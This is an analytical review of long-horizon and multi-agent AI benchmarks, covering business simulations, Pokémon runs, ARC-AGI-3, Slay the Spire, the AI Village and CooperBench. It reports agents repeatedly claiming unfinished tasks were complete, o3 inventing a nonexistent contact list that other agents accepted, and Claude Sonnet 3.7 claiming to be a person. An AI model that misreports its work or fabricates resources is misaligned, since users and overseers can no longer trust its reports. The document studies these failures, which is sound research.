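The version 2.0 results suggest that agents do not steadily deteriorate over a long session. Of 693 runs, 267 gained more than 0.05 in reward after the first half hour, while only 65 ended more than 0.05 below an earlier checkpoint. Those declines were mainly in games and puzzles, where a bad move can be hard to undo.

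The agents were much worse at detecting when they had finished. GPT-6 Astra typically first reported a task complete after seven minutes, and on tasks it never solved, it reported completion an average of 24 times. Across all models, 92 percent of completion reports came from runs that never passed. The harness checked each report and sent the agent back to work if the report was wrong. A user without a hidden grading program would have received the unfinished work, so these scores may overstate what agents achieve on their own.

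The same weakness appeared in the first version. In 14 runs, agents stopped on their own with a reward of at least 0.75 but below the pass mark. In seven of these runs, different models left the same legal task unfinished, each with about 20 minutes left.

Li and colleagues estimate that GPT-6 Astra used $664 worth of computing per failed task and $101 per solved task. These estimates use list prices and leave out the discounts that providers often give for text a model has already processed, so the true costs may be lower.

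### Running a business for months

Many people could keep a vending machine stocked. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model had runs that collapsed after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes these collapses as loops from which the models rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the collapses and when a model's context filled up, so running out of memory was probably not the main cause.

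Later models did far better on the second version of the test, which lasts a simulated year and starts each model with $500. In February 2026, its developer, Andon Labs, reported an average final balance of about $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic tried the same thing with real goods and customers in Project Vend. In the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. It sold metal cubes at a loss, let staff talk it into discounts, and for a while claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer. In a second phase, reported that December, newer Claude models had better tools and set procedures for checking prices and delivery times. The shop then had few losing weeks, though staff could still talk the agent into bad deals. Because the models, tools and procedures all changed, we can't credit the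 improvement to the models alone.

In YC-Bench, published in April 2026, the consequences of a decision take longer to appear. The agent runs a simulated start-up for a year with $200,000 and eight employees, choosing contracts and assigning staff to them. About a third of the clients at least triple the amount of work once the agent accepts a contract, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. The agent has to recognise these clients from its record of failures, but it sees only the last 20 turns of its history and a notepad it can write to at any time.

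He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. Only Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 consistently finished with more than their starting capital, and all three averaged over $1 million. Two others made a profit on average, and the remaining seven lost money. Notepad use was the best predictor of success.

| Model | Average final funds | Bankrupt runs | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 of 3 | Rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and listed clients to avoid, but once accepted a contract from that list |
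| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 of 3 | Repeated the same four commands and took 12 trap contracts, all of which failed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 of 3 | Wrote sound rules and then broke them |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 of 3 | Noted that money was running out but did not change course |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted on turn seven that it should take one task at a time, then accepted four on turn eight. The researchers see this as a gap between reasoning and execution. The test's instructions may have contributed, because they tell agents to run several tasks at once when possible. The failure to spot bad clients is harder to excuse, because the instructions warn that some clients are unreliable and tell the agent to check their history. Yet the notes from two-thirds of the runs list no clients to avoid.

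Showing the agents more of their history helped only up to a point. When He and colleagues raised the history limit from 20 to 30 turns, three of the four models earned more, and GPT-5.4 Mini more than doubled its final funds. The fourth, GPT-5.4, did worse. With even longer histories, all four fell below their best results.

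## Playing long games from start to finish

Pokémon Red came out in 1996 for the Game Boy, and many of its players were in primary school. The player walks a character around a small world, catches creatures, trains them in battles and defeats eight gym leaders and a final group of opponents. No single decision is very hard, but the player often needs something from one place to get past an obstacle in another. A small tree blocks a path until one of the player's creatures has learned a move called Cut, and a lift won't run until the player finds its key. The player has to remember these places and come back to them.

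### How a model plays Pokémon

On each turn, the harness sends the model a screenshot, usually with added labels, along with the model's notes and a record of recent turns. The model reasons in writing and chooses an action, such as pressing a button or walking to a spot on the screen. The harness carries out the action in an emulator, a program that runs old console games on an ordinary computer. When the record gets too long for the model's context, the harness replaces it with a summary. The model then loses any information that isn't in the summary or its notes.

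Gemini 2.5 Pro's original run through Pokémon Blue, which is almost identical to Red, took 106,505 turns over 813 hours in 2025. A player who loses a battle in Pokémon goes back to a healing centre and can try again, so a model can make thousands of mistakes and still finish, as long as it eventually stops repeating them. If every mistake ended the run, as simple calculations of accumulating errors assume, no model could last 106,505 turns.

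### What each harness supplied

By April 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had got nearly twice as far through Pokémon as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with about a third as many actions. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* explains why this didn't show that Gemini was the better player. Both harnesses gave the model advice on how to play, data from the game's memory, a place for notes, and a second copy of the model to criticise its decisions, but they differed in other ways.

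| | Claude's harness | Gemini's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Screenshot with a coordinate grid | Screenshot with more detailed text labels |
| Map | No text map | A text version of a small map |
| Finding a route | A tool that walks to any reachable point on the screen | A second copy of Gemini that plans routes, including to explored places beyond the screen |
| Changes to the harness | Mostly before the public run | During the run as well |

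Both models were bad at reading the game's screen, so the labels and the map helped Gemini a lot. The harness's developer, an engineer who doesn't work for Google, added the route planner midway through the run, and Gemini then completed a maze it had failed to get through. When someone asked why Gemini had done so much better than Claude, he credited his "better framework". Without a refined harness, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had trouble leaving the bedroom where the game begins.

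OpenAI's GPT-5.1 later finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer and more complex game, in 9,454 turns and 108 hours, about three times as long as a person takes. Its harness was fairly minimal but apparently still included a map. Gemini 3 Pro took about 424 hours to finish the same game with a different harness.

GPT-5.1 isn't necessarily four times as good, because the hours depend on how long the model takes to answer as well as on how many decisions it makes. Counting turns instead doesn't solve the problem, because one turn may be a single step in one harness and a walk across a town in another. A single run also depends a lot on luck. Gemini once failed a difficult section because its bag was full and it couldn't accept an item it needed. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* estimates that a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs, which would take perhaps a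 year.

Completion times can vary even for the same model on the same game. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue in 406 hours, half as long as its original run took. That figure is presumably from a later run, by which time the harness had improved.

### Four days outside a gym

Claude's harness stayed simple and changed little from one model to the next, so Claude's failures are easier to trace to the model. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the gym of Erika, the fourth leader, where the player has to cut down a tree to get in. Claude spent about four days, or 8,000 turns, walking back and forth around the top of the building looking for an open path. It tried to walk through walls and to use Cut on the roof.

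Claude knew enough about the game. It had the right move, and its attempt to use it on the roof shows it knew that getting into the gym involved using that move. The internet has many guides to Pokémon Red, and even the earlier Claude models knew the order of the gym leaders.

Poor eyesight is a better explanation, but an incomplete one. Claude Opus 4.5 could recognise doors, buildings and important characters that had confused its predecessors, but it still tended to miss things it wasn't looking for. Once, while looking for an open path, it walked right past the tree, even though the tree was visible. It noticed the tree a few minutes later on the way back, after it had given up on finding a path.

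Limited memory probably made the failure last longer. Claude could remember roughly the last 15 minutes and relied on its notes for anything earlier. When it wrote down how to get somewhere, it could usually get there again. But a wrong assumption in the notes could hold it up for days, since it had no other record to check the assumption against.

Claude also kept assuming that there was an open path it hadn't found yet, when thousands of failed turns should have made it doubt that one existed. Eventually it gave up and went to complete another part of the game. More than 13,000 turns later, it returned and found the tree almost immediately.

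The model had not changed in between, so it must already have been able to recognise the tree. Its goal and notes had probably kept it from doing so. One way to check would be to show a fresh copy of Claude the old screenshots and ask what was blocking the way. If the copy usually named the tree, better vision alone would not have prevented the failure.

Something similar happened in a maze in the Team Rocket Hideout, where Claude was looking for a lift. The only way forward was over two arrow tiles to its left, but Claude knew that the lift was to its right. It visited the spot dozens of times but seemed to notice the arrows on fewer than five visits. It once mistook a grey wall for the lift. These accounts come from people watching a single public run, so they can suggest a cause but can't show how common it is.

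### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic introduced Pokémon as a test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The next four Claude models got no further through the story. Claude Opus 4.5 got past the obstacles that had stopped them, and by March 2026, according to Karten and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached Victory Road, the last cave before the final opponents. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 reportedly finished FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, using only the images on the screen. If so, a model can now finish a Pokémon game without a map or data from the game's memory.

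Results stay flat through several models and then jump. We would expect this pattern if the earlier models lacked an ability, but steady improvement could also have produced it. Progress through the story is a poor measure of gradual improvement, because a single locked door can stop a model however well it plays up to that point. The four models that got no further than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did reach the same point faster.

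Small changes to the harness also made the Team Rocket Hideout easier. By the time Claude Opus 4.5 played, the harness labelled the arrow tiles as obstacles and waited for the character to stop spinning before taking a screenshot. FireRed is also a different game from Red, with clearer graphics, so Claude Fable 5's result can't simply be added to the earlier results on Red.

### Pokémon under standard conditions

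For their PokéAgent Challenge, Karten and colleagues ran five models in the same harness to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. The task was the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym leader. They also held a competition in the second half of 2025, in which teams could build whatever system they liked.

| Player | Time to beat the first gym leader |
|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
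| Winning team, a small network trained on the game | 40 minutes |
| Average human player | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best team relying on a language model and harness | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness | About 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organisers' harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

The best language-model team was nearly as fast as an average person. Without a harness, however, the leading models of the time completed almost none of the route. They wandered around, repeated actions that had failed and got stuck in conversations. Standard programming harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, also struggled because the models lost track of their progress. Access to tools was evidently not enough, since the successful harnesses also had memory and planning designed for a long game.

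The game kept running while the models were thinking, so these times penalise slow reasoning. The team that finished fifth by time used the fewest actions, 649 compared with the winner's 1,608. The ranking might therefore differ in a game that pauses while the models think.

### Whether battles measure something new

In a separate part of the challenge, agents fought Pokémon battles against each other. Each player knows only part of the opponent's team, both choose their moves at the same time, and chance affects the outcome. Karten and colleagues compared 16 language models' battle ratings with their scores on 49 standard benchmarks. They called battling skill "nearly orthogonal" (almost unrelated) to the benchmarks.

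Their numbers show a weaker result. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models identically and 0 if the rankings have no relation. The strongest correlation between battling and any benchmark was 0.77, which is quite high, but the highest of 49 correlations will partly reflect luck. Ignoring sign, the correlations averaged 0.45. If battling were unrelated to the benchmarks, and all 16 models had a score on each one, that average would be about 0.2 by chance alone.

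Another calculation by Karten and colleagues provides better evidence. Models that do well on one standard benchmark tend to do well on the others, so two underlying factors account for 91 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. The same two factors account for only 27 percent of the variation in battle ratings. Benchmark scores therefore help predict how well a model will battle, but they predict each other much better. Some of the remaining 73 percent is probably noise, since there were only 16 models.

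The researchers also noticed that weaker models often followed a small tactical error with further mistakes and lost battles they could still have won. Most benchmarks of separate questions can't show this, because a wrong answer to one question has no effect on the next.

### Slay the Spire at two difficulties

In Slay the Spire, the player builds a deck of cards and uses it to fight a series of enemies. The game is less forgiving than Pokémon because a single defeat ends the run. Players who win can raise the difficulty in steps called Ascension levels. Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark, released in October 2026, has models play the game through a computer-use harness, so they must read the screen and click in the right places.

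Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that the leading models win more than 90 percent of their runs at the easiest setting but 20 percent or less at the hardest. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra wins 98 percent at the easiest setting and 17 percent at the hardest. GPT-6.1 Sol has the top score at the hardest setting, 20 percent, and the other models win almost none of their runs there. Epoch estimates that the best human players win 85 percent.

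Bad luck with the cards can't account for this difference. In *Amber Eye*, 8e9f describes a program that won 90 of 100 runs with one of the game's characters at the hardest setting, so most runs are winnable, at least for that character. The program started with almost no knowledge of the game and learned by playing about 13.8 million runs, which would take a person almost 1,600 years at one run an hour without sleep. So it shows that a machine can play very well, but not that one can learn to do so from a human amount of practice.

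To check how much the models depended on published strategy advice, Epoch also tested them on Slay the Spire 2, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35 percent of runs at the hardest setting, compared with about 95 percent for the best human players. The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so Astra's higher score on the sequel doesn't mean it plays that game better. But a model that depended entirely on memorised advice should have done much worse, although some advice for the first game probably still applies to the second.

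The comparison with top players also makes the models look weaker at the game than most people. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reports the developers' figure that ordinary players win 16 percent of runs at the lowest difficulty. That figure presumably includes many beginners, but GPT-6 Astra wins more often at the highest difficulty than ordinary players do at the lowest. A high-difficulty game is not a good example of something people find easy, and a low score on one is weak evidence about everyday tasks.

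The same article describes an experiment with the harness, which translated the game into text. The agent won three of ten runs at the lowest difficulty without stored memory, and six of ten with a library of tactical rules for common situations. The result is promising, but the sample is very small. If the library had made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still have appeared almost one time in five.

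### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games, with no strategy guide to look up, that the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2026. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no rules and no stated goal. The controls are at most five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. In one game, the player has to discover by trial and error that the task involves finding a way through a maze with guards and moving patrols.

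Each game has several levels. The first is easy and teaches the controls, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't matter. There are 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones. The foundation uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models, and it deliberately made them different from the public ones.

Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, without instructions, and the median attempt took about seven minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, and a typical person would score lower.

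The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people who finished the same level. If the human baseline is *h* actions and the agent uses *a*, the agent's score for that level is

*S* = (*h*/*a*)²

with a limit on the credit for beating the baseline. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25 percent, and one that doesn't finish gets zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third.

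The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. An agent could get that score by finishing only the first of five levels in every game and using almost four times as many actions as the baseline. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

An agent that finished every game with 26 percent more actions than the baseline would score 62.7 percent, so the score isn't the share of games solved. An agent that matched the baseline on the first four of five levels and never finished the last would score slightly more, 66.7 percent. The second pattern is probably closer to what happened, because the foundation found that once leading models understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

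Models may also have been trained on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with the two earlier versions of its test, either by accident or on purpose. While solving a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, for example, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's standard numbering of colours, although nobody had supplied it. The private games are a partial safeguard, but a company could still generate thousands of games in the same style and train a model on them. Such training would make the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent a less reliable sign of general progress.

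### Which score describes the model

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 percent on the same private games. The runs differed in what the harness kept between turns. In the foundation's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes and loses its hidden reasoning after each turn. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve that reasoning and compress it when the conversation gets long.

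| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When both harnesses ran at maximum effort, the score was about 36 points higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. The effort setting made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter, but in the Standard harness most of the higher settings did much better than the lower ones. A plausible explanation is that a model needs more reasoning on each turn if it has to rebuild its understanding from notes every time.

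With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort beat the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. The adapter manages memory but contains no maps, rules or strategies for the games, so the model still had to work out how each game functions. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore overstates the adapter's role.

An earlier experiment by the foundation shows that harnesses can supply the solution. Researchers built harnesses after seeing three of the public games, then tried them on other games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0 to 97.1 percent but left it at zero on another game. A harness that helps only with certain kinds of game probably contains some of its designers' own insight. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, worked on nearly all the private games.

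The 99.9 percent score therefore better shows whether GPT-6 Astra can figure out small unfamiliar games. The 62.7 percent score is better for comparing models from different companies, since they all play under the same conditions. It may also better predict how the model will do in software that discards its reasoning between sessions and leaves it only its own notes. A trend line should use one harness throughout, because a line from 0.5 to 99.9 percent would count a change in the test as progress by the model.

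Neither score reflects cost. If the set still had 55 games, the 99.9 percent run cost about $340 per game. People received about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished.

### Learning a long game from scratch

NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises an argument by games researcher Julian Togelius and his colleagues that AI still cannot play an unfamiliar video game. Systems that learn by trial and error need millions of attempts and may fail if the colours on the screen change. Chess programs plan ahead by simulating moves, but most video games are too slow to simulate in this way. Language models have learned a lot about games, but mostly from text rather than from playing. When they finish a famous game, they rely on a harness designed for that game, and they perform much worse without the harness.

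Togelius and colleagues propose testing whether a general game player can learn any game it hasn't seen before in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours.

The PokéAgent results support the point about harnesses, at least for 2025 models, but later results weaken it. If Claude Fable 5 did finish FireRed from the screen alone, it needed much less help than earlier models. GPT-6 Astra's score falls without OpenAI's memory features, but only to 62.7 percent, which is more than 100 times the best score in March.

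ARC-AGI-3 is a stronger challenge to the claim that language models can't learn unfamiliar games. The games were new, the models had no instructions, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people did. But people usually finished or gave up within ten minutes. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike the real world, and says it isn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra has human-level general intelligence.

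The remaining argument is about learning over many hours. The weak results on EBR-bench, Epoch AI's board-game benchmark, are more direct evidence about this. Epoch chose an obscure game, Earthborne Rangers, so that models would have little prior knowledge of it. But the results date from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out.

The Slay the Spire 2 experiment gives a more hopeful result. The Decoder reports that agents that stored lessons after each run reached difficulty levels six to eight, while agents without this memory got no further than levels two to four. The model didn't change, so all the learning was in the text that the harness saved for it. That could be enough for a game whose lessons fit into short written rules, but it is less clear that it would work for skills that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words.

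A direct test of Togelius and colleagues' claim would have a model play a long game on the day of its release, before anyone has written a guide, and compare its first ten hours with its next ten. It would also need the same comparison for people who had never played the game. Slay the Spire 2 comes closest among these benchmarks, but a model can use what it knows about the first game, and Epoch's win rates don't measure how much a model improves as it plays.

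## Working with other agents and with people

A player in Pokémon or ARC-AGI-3 never has to agree on anything with anyone, but most jobs and households depend on people working together, which takes several separate abilities. Suppose two parents are organising a birthday party. They have to divide the work, so one books a hall and the other sends the invitations. The parent who books the hall has to tell the other that it's only free from three o'clock. Both have to do what they promised. Each has to keep track of what the other knows, because a parent who never saw the hall's email won't know that it bans candles. And one of them has to notice if they have both ordered a cake.

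A test of one agent on one task measures none of these abilities, because the agent that makes the plan also carries it out. It has nobody to inform, no promises to keep and no partner whose work might clash with its own. In METR's original suite, for example, agents never interact with other agents. Time horizons and most leaderboards therefore provide little information about how well an agent will work in a team. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that gives agents simulated colleagues, is a partial exception.

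### The AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents pursue open-ended goals together on the real internet. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes its first nine months. Each agent had its own computer and a Google account for email and documents, and the agents shared a group chat. Between April and December 2025, the organisers set 16 goals, such as raising money for charity or building a readership for a blog, and each goal took 20 to 80 hours. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and grew to about ten working four or five hours. At first, people could join the chat and help.

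One early goal was to organise an event. OpenAI's o3 told the other agents about a contact list of 93 people, which didn't exist. When o3 couldn't find real data, it tended to make up plausible placeholders and later treat them as real. No agent can have seen the list, but they all came to accept that it existed, and each lost more than eight hours to it. The event still took place, with help from people in the chat, and 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco for an interactive story the agents had written.

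In another episode, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product in an online shop because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded these failures in its memory as software faults, so it treated later misclicks as faults too. It concluded that it was trapped and published a plea for help. Its reports of broken software also led other agents to doubt their own computers, which were working.

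The chat could also help agents. In a contest to play the most games in a week, agents announced which games they were beating, and their rivals switched to those games. The copiers scored higher than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the contest without shared information, each agent stayed with the first game it had tried. Sharing helped because the claims were mostly true and easy to act on, although it undermined the competition.

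The organisers also let single agents attempt a few of the Village's goals. These agents were typically about as effective as the whole group. The comparison was informal, but it suggests that the extra agents added little.

Newer models did better. By the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 had not repeated o3's habits of inventing resources and abandoning goals to work on spreadsheets. In a chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches in the time Claude 3.7 Sonnet played eight. These are mostly improvements in how each agent works alone. They help the group because fewer false claims can spread, but they don't show that agents got better at checking each other's claims.

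In 2026 the organisers repeated the charity fundraiser with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents raised $510, compared with about $2,000 the year before. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to lower public interest, because people could no longer join the chat and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents produced more impressive work than the year before, including several websites, a promotional video and a quiz.

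The agents promoted their fundraiser mostly to other AI agents, on social networks built for agents. On one small blogging platform, a Claude Opus model wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Advertising a fundraiser to software instead of donors is a clear failure to consider the audience. The agents may have carried the habit over from the previous week, which they had spent interacting with agents outside the Village. The drop in donations doesn't show that the newer models are worse at fundraising, because the conditions had changed.

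Agents in the Village also have to coordinate with themselves, since the harness periodically condenses their memories. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how they leave themselves handoff notes and lessons, and argues that more records don't solve the problems that condensing creates. Gemini 3.1 noticed that agents on one network kept repeating themselves, and noted which conversations to avoid. When it later condensed its memory, this sensible note became a warning about a "context collapse within the simulation".

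### Coding agents in pairs

The Village has only one copy of each model, with one history, so the episodes show what can happen but not how often. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison on 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each task asks for two new features that are compatible but usually require changes to the same code. In the solo condition, one agent writes both features. In the paired condition, two copies of the same model write one feature each, working on separate copies of the project. They can message each other at any time but can't see each other's code.

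A program then merges the two patches, using a small AI model to resolve trivial conflicts, and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. The percentages below come from the number of tasks solved in each condition.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
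| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues report an average drop of 30 percent in one place and 41 percent in another, and a drop of about half for the leading models. The raw counts for all five models fall from 1,039 to 558, a drop of 46 percent.

The models rank in the same order in both columns, so scores for working alone predicted which model would do best in pairs, but they greatly overstated how well it would do. This is a level gap. The benchmark can't yet show a slope gap because all five models date from 2025.

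Agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, but the messages made almost no difference to how many tasks they solved. Pairs of GPT-5 agents solved 27.9 percent of tasks whether or not they could communicate. Communication helped them avoid editing the same lines, and the share of tasks that succeeded with an ordinary merge rose from 13.9 to 20.4 percent. But more elaborate merging steps resolved enough conflicts to remove this advantage.

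Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand to find out why communication helped so little. In 42 percent, an agent had clearly described its work, but its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised. The remaining 26 percent were failures to communicate, such as an unanswered question about which of two approaches to use. With only 50 cases, the order of these causes is uncertain, but about three-quarters of the failures involved something other than a missing message.

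Larger teams did worse still. In a small experiment based on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30 percent with four. Part of the drop is because more agents means more chances for one to fail. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, and each agent still succeeded as often as in pairs (83 percent of the time, since 0.83² is about 0.69), three agents would succeed in 57 percent of tasks and four in 47 percent. The actual results were lower, as we would expect if agents also got in each other's way.

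In a later version of the study, presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues added a comparison with people. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved about three. The tasks are therefore feasible for two workers who can't see each other's code. But the comparison doesn't separate teamwork from programming skill, because even the best single agent solved about half of the tasks, and a single human developer might have solved nearly all.

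Another result in the later version better isolates the effect of teamwork. On tasks where each agent could write its own feature when working alone, pairs of the best models still failed about half the time. Chance explains some of these failures, but for it to explain all of them, each agent would have to succeed only 71 percent of the time on a feature it had already solved (0.71² is about 0.5), which is possible but seems low.

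### One failure step by step

One CooperBench task involves Jinja, a tool that fills web page templates with data. Jinja has a function that groups items, such as a list of users by city. Agent 1 had to add a "case_sensitive" option, which determines whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. It should default to False, so that they count as the same. Agent 2 had to add a "reverse" option, which puts the groups in descending order.

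Both options belong in the function's signature, the part of the code that lists its inputs. If two programmers change the signature in different ways, Git, the standard tool for combining code, reports a conflict. The agents exchanged ten messages with more than 3,000 words:

1. Agent 1 announced that it would edit lines 1161 to 1230 and that both options would go in together to avoid a conflict.
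2. Agent 2 agreed to wait.
3. Agent 1 told Agent 2 where to put its own option, immediately after "case_sensitive".
4. Agent 2, working on its own copy, added both options to the signature.
5. Agent 2 reported the new signature, giving the default for "case_sensitive" as True.
6. Neither agent noticed that this contradicted the intended default, and the task failed.

At one point the paper describes both agents as adding both options, but the code it prints for Agent 1 contains only one. Either way, the main error is the default of True, which would make the function put "CA" and "ca" in separate groups unless the user asked otherwise.

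The agents had divided the lines of code successfully, but they hadn't agreed on what the code should do. Agent 1 had mentioned the correct default, but Agent 2 never confirmed it, and Agent 1 didn't react when the wrong value appeared in Agent 2's report. Agent 1 could probably have prevented the failure with one sentence that gave the exact default and asked Agent 2 to copy it.

Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents are good at agreeing where to edit but not what to write. The researchers' prompt probably contributed to this. They told agents that they "must prevent any merge conflicts" and should divide files by exact line ranges, but didn't tell them to agree on defaults or behaviour, and the agents discussed what they had been told to discuss. The researchers found that better prompts helped only marginally, but they had refined the prompt mainly to prevent conflicts.

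Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a similar failure as a social one. One agent said it was already adding a piece of code and warned its partner not to add it too. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part. The merged program kept the partner's version, which contained an error. According to Stanford HAI, a human colleague would be unlikely to disregard the warning like this because it would be insulting.

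A less social explanation is that copying a partner's code is a workable way to avoid a conflict, because Git reports no conflict when both sides have made exactly the same change. Agent 2 also tried this in the Jinja task. In both cases, the copy wasn't exact, and the agent had no way to compare it with the original. A person who couldn't see a colleague's code might make the same mistake, though the human pairs' results suggest that people usually find a way to avoid it.

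### Work that divides and work that doesn't

The features in CooperBench overlap by design, but other tasks are easier to divide among agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The study tested four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked independently and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, a coordinating agent handed out the work and reviewed the results. In the third, the agents debated with each other directly. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion. Teams and single agents had the same total budget of steps, so a team couldn't win just by doing more work.

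| Benchmark | Kind of work | Team's success relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Researching and analysing companies | 57 to 81% higher |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across many web pages | 35% lower to 9% higher |
| Workbench | Common office tasks with software tools | 11% lower to 6% higher |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in existing code | 2 to 15% lower |
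| PlanCraft | Making items in Minecraft | 39 to 70% lower |

On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, independent agents did 2 percent better than a single agent, and teams with a coordinator did 19 percent worse. The results for both coding benchmarks are rough because each model attempted only 20 tasks per benchmark.

The finance tasks suit a team because one agent can read regulatory filings while another searches the news, without waiting for its results. With a coordinator, average success rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. Looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory, so neither job needed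 its own agent. The messages about them used up steps the third agent could have spent on the task.

The equal budgets make this a fair test of how to organise a fixed amount of work. But they may understate how well teams perform in practice, because a company that adds agents usually pays for more computing too.

Kim and colleagues propose that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45 percent of tasks. One exception in their results is Workbench, where single agents completed 62.9 percent of tasks and teams of debating agents completed 66.4 percent. Their full statistical model explains only 37 percent of the variation in performance, but it correctly predicted which of the five set-ups would perform best for 87 percent of the combinations not used to fit it.

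They also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, while teams with a coordinator amplify them only 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computation that errors cause, based on the text the agents produce. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did. The coordinator's checks probably help, but by much less than the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests.

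### How teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in 1,642 recorded runs of seven multi-agent systems, using categories based on a close reading of 150 runs.

| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44.2% | An agent repeats a step it has already finished |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent ignores what another has told it |
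| Checking the result | 23.5% | The team stops without testing its work properly |

Many failures in the largest category could also happen to an agent working alone, so poor coordination, strictly defined, accounts for only about a third of all failures. These figures are shares of failures, not failure rates, and the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old by late-2026 standards. The developers of these systems assigned the agents fixed roles, while the agents in CooperBench had to organise themselves. This may be one reason coordination looks like a bigger problem in CooperBench.

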